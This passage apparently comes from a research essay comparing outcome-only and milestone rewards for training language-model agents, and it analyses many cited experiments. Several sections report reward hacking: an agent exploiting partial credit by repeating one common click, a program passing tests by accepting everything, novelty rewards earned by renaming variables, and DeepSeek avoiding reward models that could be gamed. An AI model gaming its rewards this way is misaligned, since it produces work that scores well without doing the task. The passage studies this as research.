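
Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\tilde{V}_{\max}$ is the designer's highest estimate, $\beta$ is the factor by which the estimates may be too low, and $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that the estimates can't rule out. To keep the average loss per attempt below a fixed level, the number of attempts $T$ has to grow in proportion to the number of remaining states. Ruling out half of a maze therefore halves the attempts that this part of the guarantee requires, while doubling $\beta$ quadruples them.

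The tests used small mazes and fairly good estimates, made by randomly rescaling the true values. A designer who had the true values would already know the solution. The estimates also helped much less in a single corridor, where there was no wrong direction to rule out.

### Two experiments that start from zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, to write out the path from the center of a star-shaped network to the end of a particular branch. The network had ten branches of ten points each. The model earned a reward only for a complete, correct path, and at first it never wrote one.

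Four training methods each finished with a success rate of zero. One was a variant of GRPO, and another was designed to get at least one correct answer out of several tries. The other two scored individual steps of the model's reasoning separately, which should have helped even when the final answer was wrong. All four succeeded on a much smaller network that the model could solve about 20% of the time before training.

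The step scores failed because they depended on final successes. To score a step, one of the methods has the model finish its answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then takes the difference between the two success rates. If all of these answers are wrong, both rates are zero, so the score is zero too.

The other method lets a different model finish the answers, so Prakash and Buvanesh tried helper models that could solve 65% and 85% of the networks. With these helpers, about half or more of the steps received a nonzero score. The model still didn't learn the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers' approach was too different from the model's own.

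Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got a more encouraging result with partial credit. They built DELTA, a collection of programming problems, and concentrated on puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria. The model has to write a program that accepts or rejects robots according to the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model can't have seen solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a particular pattern. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these in 128 attempts.

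Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the gains leveled off after about 100 updates, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Sun and colleagues then started with partial credit and switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more updates, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

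Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have produced a success about every 13 updates. Partial credit only had to make successes frequent enough for the outcome reward to teach the model to solve the puzzles.

These experiments seem to disagree about whether denser rewards help because they tested different things. Sun and colleagues scored each program directly with tests, so one failed program could score higher than another. The step scores on the star network had to come from correct final answers, and there weren't any. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't try rewarding the share of correct points in the path, which would have been closer to Sun and colleagues' reward.

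Neither experiment shows that an agent needs a human route. Partial credit for the share of tests passed rewards the result, but Sun and colleagues had to drop it before the model produced complete solutions. One possible reason is that a program that accepts every robot passes every test where accepting is correct. Partial credit also failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model passed somewhat more tests but never wrote a program that passed them all.

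### Easier versions of the task

Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the large networks without any intermediate rewards. They added smaller networks, with five branches of five points, to the training data without changing the training method or the outcome reward. So a model can escape zero success without milestones. Partial credit also isn't always enough to escape it, as the harder puzzles in DELTA show.

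The choice of easier tasks makes a big difference, though. When the extra networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, even on networks with ten. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Neither mixture helped with the large networks. Including all the sizes worked, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right one.

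Sun and colleagues similarly found that the model almost completely mastered the target family after practicing on other puzzles about patterns, but not after practicing on equally difficult puzzles about numbers. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) put math problems in easier formats, such as multiple choice. The model answered more of them correctly, and after training on its correct answers, it also did better on the original versions.

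Adding unrelated easy problems to training can even make a model worse at hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard math problems and found that adding 256 easy ones reduced its success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training concentrates on problems that already bring reward and slows progress on the others. In a small test with one hard problem and one easy one, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it a great deal.

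Easier tasks can therefore introduce human assumptions too. The model learned to check only two branches from the tasks people chose, even though no particular step was rewarded. It never solved a large network, so it never received the outcome rewards that would have discouraged this habit.

### Starting partway through a solution

A designer can also start the agent near the end of the task. If an agent gets each step right 80% of the time and starts with ten of 50 steps left, it finishes in 11% of attempts. Once it can do those ten steps, the designer can start it earlier.

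Qu and colleagues' method, privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), does this for math problems using the opening of a human solution. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an equal mix of problems with and without these openings, and rewarded only correct final answers. The model never trained on the human text itself. The table shows the share of hard problems it solved without help after training.

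| Training | Success in one attempt | Success within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, half with a human opening | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| The same, plus human openings | 14.0% | 36.4% |
| Imitation of full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Qu and colleagues picked problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, yet ordinary outcome rewards produced most of the improvement in single-attempt success. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time, so the model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally. The human openings mattered more for how many different problems the model could solve at all, and for limiting the harm from training on easy problems.

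The human openings also passed on human ideas. Qu and colleagues compared the model's unaided solutions to one problem after two kinds of training. In normal POPE training, the model could refer back to the human opening, and its later solution reused several of the human's concepts. In the other version, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then found a different approach, but its unaided success rate across the hard problems was lower.

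So POPE leads the model toward a human strategy without rewarding any step of it. Training on outcomes could still remove the bias toward that strategy, as with the human games that AlphaGo Master started from. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a related method that uses part of an expert's solution only when the model's own attempts have failed, so the model gets no expert help on problems it can already solve.

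### Other goals and new situations

Relabeling lets an agent learn from failed attempts, even if it never reaches the real goal. For example, if a robot arm aims for one point and stops at another, training can treat the attempt as a success at reaching the second point.

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, combine relabeling with intermediate goals that the agent picks for itself. Before each attempt, it looks through the states it has already reached and picks the state $g$ with the highest value of

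$$\alpha\big[V(s_0,g) + \beta\,\sigma(s_0,g)\big] + (1-\alpha)\big[V(g,g^*) + \beta\,\sigma(g,g^*)\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $g^*$ is the final goal. $V$ estimates how easily the agent can get from one state to another, and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about that estimate. The first bracket favors goals that the agent can probably reach but hasn't mastered, and the second favors goals that seem close to the final one. The agent adjusts $\alpha$ as it learns, and it did best when it reached about half of the goals it set, much like the even odds that self-play provides in Go.

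Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove that the number of attempts an agent needs before it can reach the final goal grows in proportion to the goal's distance from the start, rather than exponentially. The proof assumes that the agent can always get slightly further than it has before, and that it learns something about the way to the final goal from its attempts. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, the method solved problems that standard agents with a curiosity bonus never solved.

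Curiosity bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists them among the remedies for language models that rarely reach a correct answer. The bonuses don't depend on whether a situation brings the agent closer to success, so in a large environment it can spend a very long time exploring situations that are new but useless.

Relabeling and novelty rewards rely on weaker human assumptions than a list of milestones, but a person still has to define what counts as a goal or as new. For a robot, the definition may use its position, to within a few centimeters. Software is harder because two patches can differ in a thousand characters and behave identically, so a coding agent rewarded for unfamiliar text could earn a lot of reward by renaming variables.

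### More samples

The simplest option is to make more attempts. This adds no new human assumptions, although a language model's first guesses already come from human text. At a success rate of 0.1%, 3,000 attempts will probably produce at least one success, and that many may be practical for a short math problem. At a rate of one in 70,000, a team would need about 210,000 attempts at a single task for the same chance, and each attempt could involve hundreds of actions.

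Making the attempts more varied didn't help Qu and colleagues. An entropy bonus made their model's choices increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Rewarding the model for pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, worked worse than ordinary training, and the results got worse as $k$ increased. Like the ordinary reward, pass@k is zero when every attempt fails.

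### Diamonds in Minecraft

Getting a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up blocks and make things from them, is a well-known example of a long task with rare success. A player normally collects wood, makes a wooden pickaxe, mines stone, makes a stone pickaxe, mines iron ore, smelts it in a furnace and makes an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Suppose an untrained agent had a one-in-ten chance of getting each of 12 items, the last being the diamond, once it had the one before. It would get the first item in one game in ten and the diamond in one game in a trillion.

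Researchers therefore usually reward the agent for each item on the way. DreamerV3, a 2023 agent from DeepMind, earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in each game. It learned to find diamonds without human demonstrations. OpenAI's VPT agent, from 2022, also earned rewards for items, but it had first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of video. An agent that OpenAI trained with the same rewards, but that began by acting at random, earned almost nothing. Item rewards alone were enough for DreamerV3 but not for VPT, probably because DreamerV3 could make a tool with a single action, while VPT had to use a mouse and keyboard as a person does.

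Players need an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, but they sometimes find iron, and even diamonds, in village chests. Smelting iron is therefore usual but not necessary, and an agent that took a diamond from a chest would miss the rewards for the tools. The diamond is only one of 12 equal rewards, so training would favor making all the tools even if raiding villages produced diamonds more often. A designer who wanted only diamonds could make the diamond reward larger than the other 11 combined, but an agent that never gets a diamond would learn nothing from the change.

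## What milestone rewards have done for language-model agents

Unlike an agent that learns Minecraft from scratch, a language-model agent has already been trained on text about how people do most tasks, but it still fails many of the long ones. Several teams have trained such agents with and without milestone rewards. Agents usually completed more tasks with milestones, though sometimes only a few more, and the teams seldom recorded how the agents reached their goals.

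### Machine-learning contests

Zhou and colleagues reward agents for submitting a valid contest entry and for reaching successive score levels. They also trained the same models with a sparse reward, which gave 0.9 for reaching gold, up to 0.1 for correct formatting, and nothing for intermediate progress. Both versions were trained on artificial contests with so little data that an agent's code ran in about 14 seconds instead of more than three minutes. The table shows how they did on 22 real Kaggle contests.

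| Model | Reward | Valid entries | Above the median | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Sparse | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Milestones | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sparse | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Milestones | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Sparse | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Milestones | 22 | 8 | 6 |

For the largest model, milestones doubled the medal rate from 13.6% to 27.3%, but this means medals in only three more contests. If both versions had the same underlying medal rate, chance could produce a gap at least that large up to a third of the time. Milestones led to more medals at all three model sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

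The models trained on the sparse reward won 3, 4 and 3 medals, the same as before training. GRPO may be part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues sampled four attempts per group, so if an agent reaches gold 5% of the time, 81% of its groups contain no gold. In those groups the attempts differ only in their formatting reward, and GRPO scales up that small difference. Much of the training may therefore have gone into formatting.

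So the milestones outperformed an unusually harsh alternative. A reward based on the share of human competitors the agent beat would also depend only on the result, but it would give partial credit. Each milestone was either producing a valid file or reaching a score level, and none depended on how the agent built its model. The experiment supports grading results in finer steps, but it doesn't show whether rewarding human methods limits an agent.

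The benefit also depended on the software around the model. The 30B model trained with milestones won six medals in the setup it had trained in, but only three in a different setup, AIDE, which was no more than the untrained model won.

### Comparing attempts one milestone at a time

Wang and colleagues developed BEACON for agents that complete subgoals but fail the task. It detects milestones from changes in the environment. In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, these include picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated store, the agent reaches a milestone by moving to a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a game of simple experiments, provides its own subgoals.

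BEACON cuts each attempt into segments that end at the milestones. If the agent reaches milestone $k$ at step $t_k$, an earlier action in that segment, at step $t$, earns

$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

where $R$ is the full milestone reward and $\gamma$ is 0.95. An action ten steps before the milestone therefore earns about 60% of the full reward. Actions after the last milestone earn nothing.

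The method then scores each action at two scales:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{attempt}} + \lambda\,(r_t - \bar{r}_k)$$

The first term is the usual GRPO score, which compares whole attempts by whether they succeeded. The second compares the action's reward with $\bar{r}_k$, the average reward per step in segment $k$ among the attempts that reached milestone $k$. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose the full reward is 1, and one attempt picks up an apple in three steps while another takes ten. The average reward per step is 0.88. The quick attempt's actions earn 0.90, 0.95 and 1, all above average. The slow attempt's first action earns 0.63, so its second term is 0.63 − 0.88 = −0.25. Its last action earns 1, so its second term is +0.12. BEACON therefore encourages the agent to reach each milestone quickly, by whatever route, and gives credit for a good start even if the agent fails later.

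That could discourage preparation that helps only later. An agent that looks through the cupboards before picking up the apple may find the plate it will need next, but the second term counts against those extra steps. BEACON assumes that, once the agent reaches a milestone, what happens next depends on its situation and hardly at all on how it got there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only roughly true if, for example, the agent has limited time.

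The table shows the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO, another training method, compares the actions the model took in the same situation across different attempts, without using milestones.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, all tasks | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| ALFWorld, tasks that need more than seven steps | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |
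| ScienceWorld | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |

With milestone rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 14 to 17 points higher than with GRPO on the three benchmarks. These gains are much larger than those in the Kaggle contests, although Wang and colleagues used a single random seed and 128 test attempts. On ALFWorld, GiGPO, which compares individual actions but uses no milestones, achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement, so a good part of the gain there comes from comparing actions. Milestones made a bigger difference on ScienceWorld, where GiGPO improved little on GRPO.

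Wang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of BEACON to see which ones mattered.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Half of the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Attempts cut at random points instead of milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| Reward only for the action that completes a milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Equal reward for every action before a milestone | 71.8% | 64.1% |
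| Comparison of whole attempts only (ordinary GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Comparison within segments only | 23.4% | 67.9% |

The milestones have to mark real progress, since splitting attempts at random points barely improved on GRPO. They also can't replace the outcome reward. When BEACON compared attempts only within segments, its success rate on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO's. Wang and colleagues explain that this comparison can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. The same change did less harm on WebShop, where reaching the milestones usually leads to the right purchase.

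Automatically chosen milestones have a similar problem. *MileGPO* (2026) infers milestones from the agent's own attempts and reports that they can give misleading credit unless the method also weighs how reliably each one leads to success.

### Websites and phones

Web agents can often reach the same result in several ways, so a list of milestones is more likely to leave out a good route. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Gooding and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the subgoals for each task. For finding the cheapest case that holds at least 15 Nintendo Switch game cards, the subgoals were to search the store, filter by capacity, sort by price and select the first item. An agent that read through the search results could find the same case without filtering or sorting.

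MiRA rewards the agent for predicted progress rather than directly for each subgoal. A separate network, trained on successful attempts, predicts this progress on a scale from 0 to 1. MiRA adds 0.3 times each change in the prediction to the agent's reward, so a fall lowers the reward. This resembles potential-based shaping, but predicted progress doesn't return to zero when an attempt ends. The agent can keep up to 0.3 in added reward without completing the task, so the reward could favor a less successful route.

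Wang, Gooding and colleagues noticed that successful attempts at a task tend to share a core sequence of actions. They want the network to learn that sequence and encourage the agent to reproduce it. An unusual route may therefore receive less reward at first. But the network keeps learning from the agent's new successes, so it could later reward a route the agent discovers during training.

The researchers trained Gemma3-12B and tested it on 165 web tasks. After learning by imitation, it completed about 31% of them. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 35% without the progress reward and 43% with it, a difference of about 13 tasks. With the progress reward, the agent got stuck partway less often but stopped more often with a wrong answer or on the wrong page.

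*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of milestones for phone tasks, using a model with 8 billion parameters on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld. The ranges in the table come from using a smaller or larger model to judge the agent's progress.

| Training | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 21.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 63 | 21.0 |
| Adaptive milestones | 66–67 | 20.2–20.5 |
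| OS-Themis milestones | 68–70 | 18.1–18.6 |
| StainFlow | 70–72 | 18.4–18.6 |

With Zheng and colleagues' adaptive milestones, agents solved only three or four more tasks than with outcome rewards alone. OS-Themis uses several language-model agents to draw up and revise milestones.

Hao and colleagues object that a single list of milestones undervalues other good routes, such as finding a file through search or the phone's history. StainFlow tracks the things a task involves, such as a contact or a file, and gives credit when they appear on the screen or change. It solved about two more tasks than OS-Themis, a difference too small to show that the fixed lists were limiting the agent.

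Milestones also give an agent more tasks to learn from. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generated websites with built-in checkpoints, such as submitting a search, viewing a product, adding it to the cart and checking out. The researchers ran an agent four times on each of 4,000 tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward, the four attempts received different scores on only 174 tasks, so GRPO could learn from only 4% of them. Partial credit for reaching checkpoints raised the number to 767, though all four attempts still tied on the other 81% of tasks. An agent trained with partial credit improved on three outside benchmarks, but the researchers didn't report training one on the pass-or-fail reward for comparison.

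*WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025) found that a web agent performed better when it was rewarded only for producing exactly the right action than when it also got partial credit for similar text. With partial credit, the agent soon earned an average reward of about 0.6 by repeating the same common click, and its written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. Neither reward was for milestones, but the agent exploited the partial credit much as the bicycle agent had exploited its extra reward.

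### Could these experiments reveal a cap?

In the two-route example, an agent limited to the human route would have an obviously lower success rate, because the shortcut works far more often. In the comparisons above, agents trained on both milestone and outcome rewards generally did better than agents trained on outcome rewards alone. If milestones did limit them, the harm was smaller than the benefit within the training time available.

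But the success rates can show a cap only if a better route exists and the outcome-only agent finds it. These benchmarks consist of chores, purchases and office tasks that people already know how to do, so an agent that did everything the usual way, without mistakes, could score 100%. BEACON's smaller model scored 100% on two of the six kinds of ALFWorld chore. A cleverer method couldn't raise that score, although it might take fewer steps.

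Other agents score so low that being limited to human strategies would hardly matter yet. The web agent with milestones fails 57% of its tasks, and it could avoid many of those failures by carrying out ordinary methods more reliably. The contest agents from Zhou and colleagues are also well below the best human competitors. On another set of 62 contests, the 30B model trained with milestones outranked about 39% of human entries on average, up from 29% before training, so it still has plenty to learn from human methods.

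Training time also matters, because a reward that gives an early lead may not be better in the long run. The simulated robot arms with a guiding reward learned faster but ended up worse. Zhou and colleagues trained for 100 updates, BEACON ran for 150, and Hao and colleagues trained for five passes through their data. On ALFWorld, BEACON reached 60% success after about 50 updates, while GRPO took 120. That left GRPO only 30 updates to find a better strategy, if there was one.

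MiRA trained its agents in six phases, with new practice tasks based on earlier failures. With outcome rewards alone, single-attempt success leveled off near 35% instead of slowly catching up with the milestone version. This is some evidence against the idea that milestones help only at the start. It isn't conclusive, because an agent can go hundreds of updates without improving before it finds a solution, as Sun and colleagues' programming model did.

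### Clues about the agents' routes

The tests at the end of most tasks don't record the steps the agent took. According to *WebAgent-R1* (2025), the web benchmark used for MiRA checks the agent's answer, the address of the final page or the changes made to the site, and several routes may pass. A few other measurements give some idea of what the agents did.

The most direct evidence comes from a check of MiRA's subgoals. Wang, Gooding and colleagues used Gemini to judge which subgoals an agent trained with milestone rewards had completed in its attempts. About 40% of the successful attempts had missed at least one, and the researchers conclude that the agent sometimes found another valid route. Some of the missing subgoals may be Gemini's mistakes, and skipping a filter on a shopping page is hardly a new strategy. Still, the milestone rewards hadn't forced the agent to follow the list. The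 researchers didn't report the same figure for an agent trained without milestones, so we can't tell whether the rewards made such departures rarer.

They also measured pass@k for up to eight attempts at each task. After the last phase, the agent trained with milestones was 7.5 points ahead of the outcome-only agent at eight attempts, close to its lead in single attempts. If milestones had made it repeat one approach to each task, extra attempts should have helped it less than the outcome-only agent, and its lead would have shrunk as $k$ grew. Milestones therefore didn't reduce the range of tasks it could solve. However, pass@k doesn't measure whether the successful attempts used different methods.

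The phone agents trained with OS-Themis milestones took on average about two to three fewer steps than those trained on outcomes alone. They may have found shorter ways to do the tasks, or they may have made fewer mistakes while using the usual methods. If the average includes failed attempts, which can continue until they reach a step limit, solving more tasks would also lower it.

BEACON goes further and argues that its agent discovered strategies better than the example solutions. As evidence, it reports that a model trained to imitate those solutions succeeded on 43% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.4% for its own agent. But even a model trained on perfect solutions can fail if it makes a mistake, because it has never seen how to recover from one. BEACON's agent practiced in the game and could learn to recover. Showing that its strategies were better would require comparing its solutions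 with the examples, for instance by counting how often it finished in fewer steps.

As training went on, BEACON's choices of action became steadily less random, while GRPO's stayed varied. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of steady learning, since an agent with a reliable method has less need to try others. But an agent that had stopped trying other routes too early would show the same pattern.

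### An experiment that could find a cap

A better test would use a task with two known routes, only one of which passes through the milestones. In an online store, for example, customers might normally search for a product, open its page and add it to the cart, but a quick-order page could let them skip those steps by entering a product code. Researchers could build many such stores cheaply, since Zhang and colleagues generate a working website for about $2.

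Suppose a well-practiced agent completes 80% of orders by the usual route and 95% through the quick-order page. The untrained agent should succeed at least occasionally by either route, or the outcome-only version might fail simply because it never gets a reward. The untrained agent should also rarely use the quick-order page, perhaps in 1% of attempts, so that finding the better route takes some exploration.

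The researchers would train three versions with the same number of attempts and updates. The first would earn 1 only for a correct order. The second would also earn a total of 0.05 for the milestones on the usual route, and the third would earn 0.30 for them. Before any bonus, the other route earns 0.15 more than the usual one, so the 0.30 bonus makes the usual route more rewarding but the 0.05 bonus doesn't. If only the third version stayed on the usual route, the cause would be the size of the bonus. If the second also stayed there while the first switched, the milestones would have interfered with exploration. The training method shouldn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, because then even the 0.05 bonus could determine which route the agent learns.

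The researchers would need to record which route each attempt took and continue training until all three versions stopped improving. They would also need many separate training runs, because one agent may settle on a route early and follow it in thousands of attempts. If 8 of 10 outcome-only runs ended up using the quick-order page and only 2 of 10 milestone runs did, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

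## What language models discover from outcome rewards alone

In the best-known attempt to avoid human-designed steps, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a language model for correct answers without prescribing how it should reason. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), justifies this on the grounds that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration", which is close to the bitter lesson.

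### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Companies usually pretrain a language model to predict text, then train it to imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage. Its researchers argue that people often leave the checking and second thoughts out of the solutions they write up, so a model that imitates those solutions won't learn to check its work.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO, sampling 16 answers to each question and about 5.3 million answers in all. The reward had two equally weighted parts. One was for a correct result, such as a final answer that matched the reference or a program that passed its tests. The other was for format, which meant putting the reasoning between a pair of markers before giving the answer. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning.

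On AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's score. During training, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

This evidence doesn't show whether outcome rewards can improve a model that almost never succeeds. At a success rate of 15.6%, only about 7% of groups of 16 attempts at the same problem would contain no success if all the problems were equally hard. Because difficulty varies, the share could be much higher. A model that solved a fifth of the problems 78% of the time and never solved the rest would have the same average success rate, but 80% of its groups would contain no success, though the other 20% would still give it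 plenty to learn from.

Some of DeepSeek's training questions were also easy to get right by luck. They included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. A model that guesses at random among four options 16 times has a 99% chance of being right at least once.

DeepSeek saw no great improvement over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on long software engineering tasks. It did little reinforcement learning on them because each solution takes so long to test.

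### Why DeepSeek didn't reward reasoning steps

For reasoning problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, which are networks trained to score a model's work. It had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, where training produces answers that score well without being good. Retraining them to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power. DeepSeek did use learned rewards to make the final R1 model more helpful and less harmful, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates of one training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

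The researchers list rewards for individual reasoning steps among their failed attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic judgments weren't reliable enough, and human judgments would have taken too much work.

They describe a related problem with methods that predict the final reward from a partial answer. As answers get longer, the model more often goes back and contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the opening becomes a weaker guide to the final result. A judge of individual steps would have the same problem. If the model writes down a wrong equation, notices the mistake and fixes it, a penalty for the equation lowers the score of a successful attempt, and the model might learn to avoid trying things out.

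These are mostly objections to unreliable judges. They don't apply in the same way to a milestone that a computer can check, such as whether a program compiles.

### The return to human-styled reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public version, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to the original pretrained model and first trained it to imitate a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The researchers say they did this mainly to make a better product, since users find first-person reasoning more natural.

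Most of the content of these examples came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers collected its correct and reasonably readable solutions. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The examples therefore presented the machine's reasoning in a human style. The researchers acknowledge that the raw version may have potential that human priors don't capture.

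The table compares the models on two mathematics contests (AIME and CNMO), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competitive programming (Codeforces).

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 1,444 |
| After imitating human-styled examples | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 1,687 |
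| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 |

The model that scored 59.0% had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek attributes its weaker reasoning to the small number of human examples, so the score doesn't show that human examples themselves do damage. After further training, the final model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME and much higher in programming, but still lower on CNMO and the science questions.

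These mixed results are the closest the paper comes to testing its hypothesis. A fair test would first train one of two identical copies of the model to imitate human solutions, then give both the same reinforcement learning. In the paper's comparison, the examples to imitate came from a machine, and the later training differed in several ways.

One difference was a reward for using a consistent language, equal to the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek added this to the other rewards, so it could be worth as much as a correct answer. Suppose mixing two languages equally raised the model's success rate from 70% to 80%. Leaving aside the format reward, mixing would earn 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 on average, while sticking to one language would earn 0.7 + 1 = 1.7. Training would favor sticking to one language even though it succeeded less often, just as large milestone rewards favored the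 human route over the shortcut.

DeepSeek tested the language reward and found that it made the model perform slightly worse, but kept it so that people could read the result. This is a small but fairly direct example of a human preference about *how* to reason lowering performance somewhat.

### What pretraining leaves in the model

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers say that this text exposed the model to many examples of reasoning, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

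When DeepSeek removed human solutions from one stage of training, the model still had the human strategies it had learned in the previous stage. The checking that seemed to emerge during the later stage may also have come from the earlier one. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier research that found backtracking and verification in pretrained models before any reinforcement learning. The model may also have picked up "wait" from human text, since people write it when they notice a mistake.

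This prior affects what the model explores. Suppose it tries a familiar method in 30% of its answers and an unusual one in one in 100,000. Over 5.3 million answers, the familiar method would appear about 1.6 million times and the unusual one about 53 times, scattered across different problems. Training would have far more chances to improve the familiar method, even though the rewards don't specify a method.

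Dropping milestones therefore removes the bias toward human strategies from the reward, but not from the language model. As with AlphaGo Master, training can weaken the initial bias, but only if the model tries other methods that earn more reward.

### Sharper skills or new ones?

Researchers disagree about how far outcome rewards take a model beyond what it could already do. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared pretrained models with versions of the same models trained further by reinforcement learning. On several mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better with only a few attempts, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds.

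Suppose a pretrained model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves each of 70 of them in 60% of its attempts and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 8 | 15% | 70% |
| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems in total. Training may have made its attempts more alike, so that its rare successful approaches disappeared.

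If Yue and colleagues are right, outcome rewards mostly make a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. An agent trained without milestones would then be limited by its pretraining, and therefore largely by human text.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning improved the results for every value of $k$. However, the measure depends on judging the reasoning reliably, which DeepSeek found difficult.

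Another reply is that Yue and colleagues tested fields where reinforcement learning had the least to add. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that some researchers argue that pretrained models catch up only in fields that their pretraining covered well, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. The ProRL team, which trained a model for an unusually long time, takes this view. *The Invisible Leash* itself concludes that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a model can solve.

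A single training run may both shrink and expand a model's range. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes a two-stage account of how this could happen and cites experiments in which training occasionally produced correct solutions that the original model had not found.

The programming puzzles from Sun and colleagues are one of the clearest cases of expansion, but their model first had to be trained with partial credit. Outcome rewards worked on Prakash and Buvanesh's star networks only once the training data included easier versions.

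*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. The model never solves the problems that most require new ways of reasoning, so those problems provide no reward to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum, which orders training problems to help the model learn, can expand the range of problems it can solve. If so, the limit Yue and colleagues found applies to training on outcomes without guidance, and adding some may widen the range of strategies a model can learn.

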